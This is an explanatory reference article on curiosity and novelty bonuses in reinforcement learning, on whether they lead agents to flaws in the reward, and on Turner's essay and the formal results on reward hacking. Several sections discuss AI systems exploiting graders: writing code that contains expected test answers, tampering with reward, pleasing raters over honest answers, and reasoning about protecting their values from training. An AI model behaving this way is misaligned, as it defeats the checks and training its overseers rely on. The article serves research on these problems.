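# Curiosity and novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning, and whether they lead agents to flaws in the reward

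## Rewards, unvisited states and two kinds of exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to receive more of them. Its designers choose the reward to represent a task, but they can choose badly. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A reward flaw is a state or behaviour that the agent can reach and that gives high reward even though the agent has not done the intended task. An exploit is behaviour that collects reward through such a flaw, or through a fault in the game, simulator or grader.

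Curiosity and novelty bonuses are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers add them because in many environments an agent acting at random rarely receives the extrinsic reward, which is the reward designers attach to the task. The bonuses also matter for safety, because they may lead an agent to a flaw in the reward that it would not otherwise have visited. Some people, drawing on the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, hold that a flaw does little harm if the agent never visits it.

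### A game of twenty states

A state is the situation the agent is in at a given moment. The agent's policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. The agent picks an action according to these probabilities, and the environment produces a new state and a reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game played until the last life is lost. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. Training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

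An invented game has twenty states in a row and two actions, "left" and "right". Every episode starts in the first state, where "left" ends the episode with a reward of 1, which is the task the designers intended. In any later state, "left" ends the episode with no reward. "Right" moves the agent one state along with no reward, but the twentieth "right" in a row leads to a faulty state that the designers overlooked, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode.

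### What the learning rule can see

Policy-gradient methods are a large family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays an episode, adds up the rewards and changes the policy's parameters by

Δθ = α · G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here θ is the policy's parameters (in a neural network, its weights), and π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability the policy gave to the agent's action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. G is the return of the episode, and α is a small step size. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π makes this action more probable in this state. The update adds up these gradients and multiplies the sum by the return. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, this makes actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less probable.

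The sum runs over the steps of the episode, so states the agent did not pass through contribute nothing to it. The update estimates an exact gradient, which, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is an expectation over the states the agent visits under its current policy. A flaw in the reward enters that expectation, weighted by the chance of reaching it. If that chance is one in a million per episode, the agent will most likely not reach the flaw in a training run of a hundred thousand episodes.

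Suppose each of the twenty states has its own single parameter, both actions start equally likely, and α is 0.1. If the agent presses "left" at once and receives 1, the sum has one term. The first state's parameter moves by 0.05, and the probability of "left" there rises from 50% to about 51.2%. The other nineteen parameters don't change. The update would be the same whether the reward in the faulty state were zero, 100 or a million.

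Suppose the agent presses "right" twenty times by luck. The sum has twenty terms, the return is 100, and each parameter moves by 5. This one visit raises the probability of "right" in every state to 99.3%, and the chance of repeating the whole walk from about one in a million to 87%.

That jump is largely due to the size of the reward. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) mention a common practice in game-playing research of keeping only the sign of each reward, so that 100 counts as 1. Under that rule, the lucky episode moves each parameter by just 0.05, and the chance of a second visit rises only to about one in 640,000. The agent still finds the intended reward in half of its episodes. An agent can therefore reach a flaw without learning to use it.

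The claim that unvisited states don't affect training needs two qualifications. First, the visits need not come from the policy being trained. REINFORCE trains a policy on its own current behaviour, but Murphy also describes off-policy methods, which train one policy on data from another, including earlier versions of the agent and human demonstrators. With those methods, a flaw in the reward enters training if any of the behaviour in the data reached it.

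The second is that neural networks generalise. In the example, each state had its own parameter, and Murphy notes that nothing carries over between entries in such a table. A network uses the same weights for all states, so an update made in the first state also shifts the action probabilities in the twentieth. The reward in the faulty state still has no effect on that shift, but the shift may greatly raise or lower the agent's chance of reaching that state. For example, an agent that has learned to press "left" in the first state may well have become more likely to press "left" in every state.

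An agent can also reach a distant state because its network has learned to predict the same action everywhere and that action happens to lead there. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) discusses a chain in which one of two actions is correct in each state, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. When the correct action is the same in every state, a network easily comes to predict that action everywhere and then suddenly solves the whole chain. When the experimenter instead picks each state's correct action at random while setting up the chain, this shortcut disappears and the task regains its full difficulty.

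### Undirected and directed exploration

How soon an agent reaches a state it has never seen depends on how it explores. Most discussions start from Sebastian Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected and directed exploration. In undirected exploration, the agent tries new behaviour only through randomness in its actions, while in directed exploration it uses some record of its past to seek unfamiliar states.

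*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists two common undirected methods, ε-greedy and softmax. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. A softmax agent draws every action at random but favours the ones it rates higher. A policy-gradient agent does something similar when it samples actions from its own policy. Murphy reproduces a comparison of ε-greedy and softmax with two actions and ε set to 0.1. The ε-greedy agent has a 5% chance of taking the worse action, whether the estimated values are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. The softmax agent has practically no chance of taking it in the first case and a 45% chance in the second. Neither method considers whether the agent has visited a state before.

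In the game of twenty states, uniformly random actions produce twenty "rights" in a row with probability (½)^20, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. Each additional state doubles that number. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) makes the same calculation for its own chain and finds that the number of episodes undirected exploration needs grows exponentially with the chain's length.

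Learning makes matters worse. Once an ε-greedy agent rates "left" best in the first state, it presses "right" there in 5% of episodes. If it still has no preference in the later states, it now reaches the faulty state about once in 10.5 million episodes. If it is a network that has generalised "left" to the whole row, it needs twenty random exceptions in a row, and the wait becomes some 10²⁶ episodes. For practical purposes the flaw does not exist. (For a designer who worries about flaws this is welcome, though it comes from the agent's poor exploration and would hide a good outcome at the end of the row just as well.)

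Undirected methods can do better than this. Murphy describes the problem with ε-greedy as "dithering", or constantly changing course, and reports a simple remedy in which the agent holds each random action for a random number of steps. An agent that picked "right" and held it for twenty steps would arrive in a single episode, without keeping any record of where it had been. This works better in a straight corridor than on a route with many turns.

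Directed exploration needs a memory. Murphy's basic version keeps track of how often the agent has tried each action in each state and pays an exploration bonus, also called intrinsic reward, that is large when the number is small. The agent then learns from a sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × exploration bonus

The weight β sets how much novelty counts relative to the task reward. In the game of twenty states, the agent gives up a certain reward of 1 each time it walks right, so a bonus much smaller than 1 will seldom draw it away from the first state, and one that stays large will keep it wandering after there is nothing left to find. A good weight is hard to choose in advance. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) adds the bonus without a weight, but divides it by a running estimate of how much the returns from it vary, because its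 raw size differs greatly between environments and over the course of training. The main candidates for measuring unfamiliarity are prediction errors and visit counts.

The bonus doesn't change the form of the policy-gradient update, which still sums over visited states only. The return G now includes the bonus, so a step into an unfamiliar state becomes more likely even if it earned no extrinsic reward, and this changes which states the agent visits.

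The simplest directed agent for the game of twenty states has no trained policy. It remembers the states it has reached and the actions it has tried. In every episode it returns to the farthest state it has reached and takes an action it has not tried there. In the worst case it tries "left" first in each state, so the first episode ends in the first state, the second in the second state, and so on up to the twentieth, and it reaches the faulty state in episode 21. If it chooses between untried actions by tossing a coin, it needs 11 episodes on average. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the contrast in general terms. Directed exploration can need an amount of experience that grows polynomially with the number of states, while undirected exploration in general needs an amount that grows exponentially. The book adds that directed methods do not carry over easily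 to environments with very many states, where an agent may never see the same state twice.

Getting back to a distant state matters as much as trying a new action there. An agent that takes a random wrong step 5% of the time would complete the nineteen moves to the twentieth state in about 38% of its attempts. *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this on a chain of 40 states, where the agent starts in the middle, the goal is at the left end, and moving up or down sends the agent back to the start. An agent with a count-based bonus and ε-greedy noise took a long time, because in many runs a random action undid its progress. An agent that first travelled to a chosen state, and acted at random only after arriving, did not have this problem.

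Researchers normally build such chains to show that directed exploration is useful. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent starts next to a state that gives a reward of 0.001, the state at the far end of the chain gives a reward of 1, and the agent needs a strong bonus to leave the small reward. The game of twenty states also has a modest reward nearby and a large one far away, but its large reward is a mistake rather than the goal. Neither the bonus nor the update depends on whether the large reward is intended.

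### Atari games, sticky actions and Montezuma's Revenge

Much of the evidence on exploration bonuses comes from video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the standard software for this work. It runs the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and gives the agent the screen image and a choice of 18 joystick actions at 60 frames per second of game time. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. The software can also save the exact state of a game and restore it later, which is impossible with a physical robot.

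A game's score is an extrinsic reward designed for human players, and a high score does not always reflect progress toward the game's goal. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal.

They were more concerned that the emulated console has no randomness. Every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To show this, they tested the Brute, an algorithm that ignores the meaning of the screen, stores the histories it has played through, and repeats the best one with occasional random changes. It averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural-network agent.

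Their remedy was sticky actions: at every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308, and DQN's only to 3,123. Sticky actions also interfere with some exploits. Machado and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit bugs in the game Q*bert through a perfectly timed sequence of actions, which sticky actions would disrupt. An exploit that needed twenty changes of button, each on an exact frame, would succeed about three times in a thousand attempts, but one that let the agent correct for repeated actions would still work.

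Montezuma's Revenge became the usual Atari game for testing exploration. The player moves through rooms full of skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges, and collects keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and Burda and colleagues describe its rewards as hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. They report an average human score of 4,753. PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, scored 2,497 without a bonus, about the same as other methods without special exploration.

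Search is not the only difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. According to Burda and colleagues, even an agent that acts at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes from the first room once every few million. These are short intervals in training runs of hundreds of millions of frames or more. Machado and colleagues found that DQN occasionally received reward in the game but did not learn to obtain it consistently. Beyond the first rooms, the distances are too long to cover by chance. The end of the level is also hard for an agent that takes rewards as soon as they are available. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door and is then gone, and the last room lies behind two doors. To get there, the agent must walk past two other doors that are easier to find and would give reward immediately.

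## The argument that unvisited flaws are harmless, and the replies

One argument is that designers can ignore a reward flaw the agent never reaches, because a policy-gradient update uses only the states the agent has passed through. The best-known case for this conclusion is *Reward is not the optimization target*, a July 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. The claim about unvisited states is one step in his argument against a broader idea, that a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will end up pursuing reward itself and will take control of whatever delivers it. Researchers call that behaviour wireheading or reward tampering.

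### Agents that do not try everything

Turner argues that reward is a signal that changes the agent rather than a goal for it to pursue. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its trash-handling behaviour. Later the robot learns that the button triggers these updates. Turner thinks it still has no motive to press the button, because no update has strengthened button-pressing.

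The convergence theorems in textbooks seem to contradict him. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, a simple algorithm of this kind, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state, whether or not an agent has been there, and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries of neighbouring states. In the game of twenty states, if each step of delay takes 10% off a reward, the first sweep through the table gives the twentieth state a value of 100, the second gives the nineteenth state 90, and the twentieth gives the first state 13.5. That is more than the intended reward of 1, so the resulting policy is to walk right, to the faulty state.

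Turner's version involves a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration would carry the drug's value back, place by place, until the best policy was to travel there and take it. People don't behave like this, and Turner explains that the theorems don't apply to them because they require an agent that learns from experience to keep trying every action in every state. A real agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself, so nobody should expect a general-purpose agent to explore that way. Turner concludes that its learning algorithm won't make it explore wireheading either.

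The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can leave almost everything untried and still find a particular flaw, depending on where it goes. Stray wrote in an online comment that reinforcement learning maximises reward subject to the exploration policy. In the game of twenty states, a simple directed explorer soon found the flaw that an ε-greedy agent would practically never reach. Turner's argument relies on what the agent leaves untried, and exploration bonuses change that, but his essay doesn't discuss them.

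He considers an agent that hits the reward button early in training, while it is still exploring. The next update would then make it more likely to press the button again. His reply is to keep the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do. This is sensible advice about a button, because the designers know where it is. But they can't keep the agent away from a flaw they have overlooked, and most of the flaws in this report are ones the designers overlooked.

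Turner has narrowed the essay twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent learns what to do without learning a model that predicts the consequences. Critics consider this a large concession, because an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the best one is choosing its actions for their reward, and they expect the most capable agents to plan in a similar way. The note matters less for curiosity in games, because many agents with exploration bonuses, including that of Burda and colleagues, learn by PPO, which the post still covers.

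### Can an agent choose to stay away?

The discussion of Turner's essay produced a further argument about agents that can foresee how training would change them. Suppose an agent has come to value finishing its task, which has always brought reward. It then realises that some untried situation would give high reward even if it didn't finish the task, and that this reward would change what it values. It now has a reason to avoid that situation, as many people have a reason to avoid addictive drugs. On this account the agent deliberately leaves some situations unexplored, so a flaw could remain unvisited however capable the agent became. Turner argues similarly that if the trash robot cares about trash, it will decline to press a button that would stop it caring.

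One objection is that this argument only works when the agent can avoid the flaw. If people rate an agent's answers, then for almost any question some answer will please the raters slightly more than the best honest one. The agent cannot avoid this flaw by staying away from certain states, and updates favour pleasing the raters from the start. Defenders reply that a slight advantage in reward need not determine what the agent learns, because other pressures in training, such as penalties on large weights, may favour the honest policy.

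A second difficulty is that an agent with foresight may have reason to exploit the flaw. Refusing the tempting reward protects its values if training strengthens individual decisions as they occur. But if training keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward, as natural selection does with organisms, an agent that wants its values to survive should collect all the reward it can, including through the flaw.

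Another, milder view is that a visit does little damage. The forum post *peligrietzer's shortform* gives the example of taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The drug directly reinforces the habit, but the person also learns what the habit leads to, dislikes that for other reasons, and ends up more opposed to it than before. Because reinforcement is gradual, an agent can often try something and still turn against it. But how gradual it is depends on the size of the reward. In the game of twenty states, a single lucky visit taught the exploit when the reward counted in full.

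An exploration bonus weakens the argument from foresight, because the bonus is itself a reinforcer. For an agent that chooses between "left" and "right" in the first state, the average policy-gradient update is

average change toward "right" = α · p · (1 − p) · (return after "right" − return after "left")

where p is the probability of "right" and α is the step size. The agent's reluctance enters only through p. If it foresees trouble and presses "right" once in a thousand episodes, it learns about 250 times more slowly than an agent that is undecided. But the direction of learning depends on the difference in returns. Suppose the bonus for entering the second state is 2. "Left" earns 1 and "right" earns at least 2, so every occasional slip pushes the agent, on average, toward the states it meant to avoid. And because it seldom goes there, the second state remains unfamiliar and the bonus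 does not shrink.

The agent may still avoid the flaw. If it gives "right" a probability of exactly zero, it never receives the bonus and never learns from it, although the usual network policies don't output exact zeros. In a large environment, it may also find enough harmless novelty elsewhere. Neither helps if the search algorithm chooses the destination, as in the simple directed explorer, because it doesn't use a policy that could steer away from the flaw. In any case, the argument from foresight hardly applies to agents that play Atari games, which have no model of their own training and so cannot foresee what a reward would do to them.

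### Discovery, training and motivation

The dispute mixes up discovery, training and motivation, which can happen separately. The cases in the rest of this reference need all three.

Discovery means the search reaches the reward flaw. Training means an update then makes the exploit likely enough that the agent uses it. Motivation means the agent comes to want reward for its own sake, so it would look for another way to get it if someone repaired this flaw.

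A search program can discover an exploit and store it in an archive, a collection of states or programs it has already found, without anyone training a policy on it. An agent can also reach a flaw during training and learn almost nothing from it, as in the example where only the sign of the reward counted. And an agent can learn an exploit thoroughly without wanting reward. If training has taught an agent to walk right in the game of twenty states, and the designers then remove the reward of 100 and stop training, the agent will keep walking right. It has learned a habit, and its behaviour so far doesn't show that it cares about the reward.

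*Reward is not the optimization target* is mainly about motivation. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. This definition is loose enough that the agent that walks right seems to meet it. That agent passes up the intended task for the reward of 100 every time, but it would still walk right after the reward was removed. To tell whether an agent is pursuing reward or repeating a learned behavior, someone has to move the reward and see whether the agent follows.

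When language models began to exploit their graders, which researchers call reward hacking, many readers took it as proof that Turner was wrong. He has since replied that the term covers two behaviours. An agent may try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. Or it may find an unintended way to satisfy the grader, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. Turner says that his essay was about the first behaviour, and that nearly all the observed cases are examples of the second.

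This is a fair reading of the essay, but it makes the essay much less reassuring. A program that passes its tests only because it contains the answers is useless whatever the motive behind it. Critics also say that Turner's distinction is too fine, and that in practice training does optimise reward in language models. This is hard to settle from behaviour alone, because a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may want reward, or may be repeating a phrase it learned from text about AI and mean only that it wants to do well.

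Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it by itself. His earlier reasoning relied partly on agents initially not knowing what reward is, so training would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins.

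Exploration bonuses affect what an agent discovers, which in turn affects its training. The formal results also concern discovery and training, since they treat an agent as a policy with a return and have no term for what it wants.

### Which pairs of rewards are safe

Suppose designers have one reward function in mind and train with another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy by the second can never make it worse by the first. For a given environment and a given set of policies, they call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

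J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. This is always the case when both rewards rank all policies identically, which the paper calls equivalent, or when one reward gives every policy the same return, which it calls trivial.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks a worse selection above a better one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse.

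The main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. On any such set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The set of all policies qualifies, so the only non-trivial, unhackable substitute for the intended reward there is one that ranks every policy in the same way. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we keep only policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best, or only policies that take one action in each state with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1.

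The reason is easiest to see for policies that can remember the past. If both rewards share a best policy and a worst policy, an agent with memory can toss a biased coin at the start to choose which of the two to play. For any other policy, some bias of the coin gives the same return as that policy under R₁, and some bias gives the same return under R₂. If the two biases differ, a coin with a bias halfway between them does better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. If the two biases are equal for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies alike. Proving the result for policies without memory takes more work.

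In the game of twenty states, the intended and actual rewards can rank two similar policies differently. Policy A presses "left" 99% of the time in the first state and 90% of the time in the others. Policy B presses "left" 98% of the time in the first state and "right" 90% of the time in the others. A scores slightly higher on the intended reward, with 0.99 against 0.98. B scores higher on the actual reward, averaging 1.25, because it reaches the faulty state in about 0.27% of its episodes. Both policies nearly always do the intended task, and both are close to deterministic.

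The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in the set differ in how often they visit the various states and actions, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it and not equivalent to it. This guarantees that some safe substitute exists, but not that the designers' reward is one. The game's own reward is hackable even when comparing only "always left" and "always right".

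Skalse and colleagues say their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. It counts a reward as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, whichever policies training will pass through. They suggest that later work should weigh each pair by the probability of meeting it, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Turner's claim is about this probability, which poor exploration makes small for distant flaws but a novelty bonus can make large.

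*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a hackable reward relative to a base policy. The substitute reward must correlate with the true one over the states and actions that this policy visits, but the two may differ without limit where the policy rarely or never goes. The substitute is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition for its own guarantees, describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

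The definition fits the game of twenty states well. If the base policy presses "left" 95% of the time in the first state and tosses a coin in the others, the intended and actual rewards have a correlation of about 0.996 over the steps it takes, because it almost never receives the 100. A designer who checked the reward against this policy's experience would find nothing wrong, but the optimal policy for the actual reward earns no intended reward.

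### Agents that have seen every state

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study what happens after an agent discovers a flaw in its reward. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The two rewards are equal in most states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

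Their first theorem is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half of the largest worst-case regret an agent can have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it cannot tell which of the two rewards is corrupt.

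Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. They still construct environments with n risky states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward does equally badly, for almost any prior beliefs. After visiting every state, it settles on one, and there is another environment with identical observations in which that state is the worst.

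Both agents explore fully before they settle, so the theorem assumes what Turner says won't happen. It therefore shows little about how soon a real agent finds a flaw. It does show that an agent that has seen everything may be unable to recognise which state is the flaw if it has only observed rewards to go on.

One change that helps without reducing exploration is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state, for example from a human's assessment that it receives in the lab. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the state is corrupt, meaning that the rewards observed there can be wrong, the agent has no other evidence to correct the error. If at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states,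 then some exploration policy learns the true reward in finite expected time. With one corrupt state, observing from three different states is enough, because at least two of the observations must be right.

The other change is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among good options instead of always taking the best. Everitt and colleagues define an agent that wanders until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and the easy conditions hold, a suitable threshold keeps the agent's long-run regret below 1 − (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. The agent visits every corrupt state but is unlikely to settle in one.

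They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state, took random actions 10% of the time and ran for a million steps. With four goal tiles, it averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The best quantilising agent averaged 0.92 observed and 0.77 true, though results varied widely between runs. With a single goal tile, the quantilising agent's true reward was at most 0.38, since it had less to choose from besides the corrupt tile. Q-learning found the flaw without an exploration bonus, as one would expect on a grid this small.

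### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, took the opposite approach to Turner's and asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to satisfy a very general guarantee. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1. By this definition, an agent that has fallen into a pit still counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from there.

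The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to receive near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either make the event happen or lose access to it. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed policy would have at least some fixed probability of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which the paper calls "incapacitated".

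The proof depends on a lemma that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions in every recurring situation. Suppose it tries some sequence ten times and then stops for good. Some possible environment would have looked exactly the same so far but would give maximal reward forever after an eleventh attempt. In that environment the agent would fall short of the optimum indefinitely, which would violate the guarantee. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through a thousand attempts is about 0.004%.

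The theorem doesn't require the event to be destruction, so the event can also be the agent's arrival at a reward flaw. The game of twenty states meets the conditions, since the first state keeps recurring and even the exploit gives reward only on every twentieth step. An agent with this guarantee would be certain to reach the faulty state. An exploit that gave near-maximal reward forever would break the no-heaven assumption, but as long as it stayed within reach, the agent would still have to do almost as well as a policy that used it.

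The guarantee is closely linked to curiosity. Simple randomness doesn't meet it in general environments, and most of the agents known to meet it use some measure of what they expect to learn. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn from doing so. Practical exploration bonuses are far weaker. They shrink as states become familiar, they have no such guarantee outside restricted settings, and training runs end. The theorem describes a limit that these bonuses move toward, so it doesn't predict what a curious Atari agent will do in a billion frames.

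Cohen and colleagues partly agree with Turner, because they don't think a sensible agent should explore this much. They show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by Bayesian reasoning and maximises expected reward, may stop exploring. In their simplified version, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a one-half probability that it always gives 0. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent always takes the 0.5 from then on.

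So an agent that pursues reward as directly as possible can leave a large reward undiscovered because it expects to lose more reward by searching than it would gain. An exploration bonus can make searching worthwhile. In the same example, a bonus of 0.5 for trying the uncertain action would add 0.05 to the value of an attempt on the paper's scale, bringing it to about 0.505, and the agent would keep looking.

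Cohen and colleagues propose their own agent, Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The designers have to trust the mentor not to cause whatever they are worried about, but the mentor need not recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar.

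## Prediction-error curiosity and the noisy TV

One of the oldest ways to measure unfamiliarity is to check how badly the agent predicts what happens next. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The exploration bonus is the size of the model's error. It is small in familiar places, where the model is usually right, and large in new places, where the model has had no chance to learn.

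The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of artificial curiosity in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write his reward as

bonus = ‖ f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁ ‖

Here f(sₜ, aₜ) is the model's prediction, sₜ₊₁ is the actual next state, and the double bars give the distance between them. In the same year Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding the agent for the model's improvement instead of its error, because some errors never go away.

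### Errors that never fall

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a model's prediction error can be high:

1. The model has seen few similar examples.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The model lacks information it needs, or is too simple for the problem.
4. Training fails to find the best predictions the model could make.

Only the first is novelty, and it shrinks as the agent gathers examples. The other three can persist no matter how often the agent returns, and a bonus computed from the error rewards the agent for all four.

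A coin flip shows the problem with randomness. Let heads be 1 and tails 0, and let the bonus be the squared error. If the model predicts a number p, its average error is

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = ¼ + (p − ½)²

Learning removes the second term, because the model's estimate soon settles on p = ½, but learning can't reduce the first. After a million flips there is nothing left to learn about the coin, and the bonus is still 0.25 per flip.

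Suppose this coin is in the first state of the twenty-state game, with a third action, "flip", that leaves the agent where it is. Suppose also that the model's squared error on each step to the right starts at 1 and halves with every visit. Each step can then yield a total bonus of at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 over all of training, and all twenty steps together can yield at most 40. The coin yields 40 in 160 flips and continues to yield ¼ per flip after that. An agent trained on the bonus alone will eventually earn more by flipping the coin than by doing anything else.

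Random events with more possible outcomes give a larger bonus. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the bonus in general as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. For a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the event, a measure of its randomness. A fair coin gives 1 bit per flip, a die about 2.6 bits per roll, and a screen of a thousand random black and white dots 1,000 bits. The agent would therefore leave the coin for a television showing static. Researchers call this attraction to unpredictable events the noisy-TV problem.

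### Predicting features instead of pixels

Agents that learn from images face this problem constantly, because most images contain something unpredictable. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so a bonus for errors in predicting pixels would keep the agent looking at the tree. They divide the things that change an agent's view into those it controls, those it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as another driver's car, and those it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves, which a useful bonus should ignore.

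Their intrinsic curiosity module tries to do this with two networks. The inverse model turns two consecutive screens into short lists of numbers, called features, and guesses from these which action the agent took in between. Training improves only this guess, so the features have no reason to describe leaves. The forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The bonus is the forward model's error:

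bonus = (η/2) · ‖ φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁) ‖²

where φ(sₜ₊₁) is the feature list for the next screen, 288 numbers in their experiments, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the forward model's prediction of it, and η sets the scale.

They tested the module in a version of the shooting game Doom in which the agent must find a vest in a nine-room map, with a reward of 1 for the vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started about 270 steps away, A3C, a policy-gradient method, never found the vest without a bonus and always found it with the module. From 350 steps away, the module reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, while A3C alone and a version that predicted pixels always failed. In another test, they filled 40% of the image with white noise. The module still reached a perfect score from 270 steps away, but the pixel version, which had managed the same task without the noise, did much worse.

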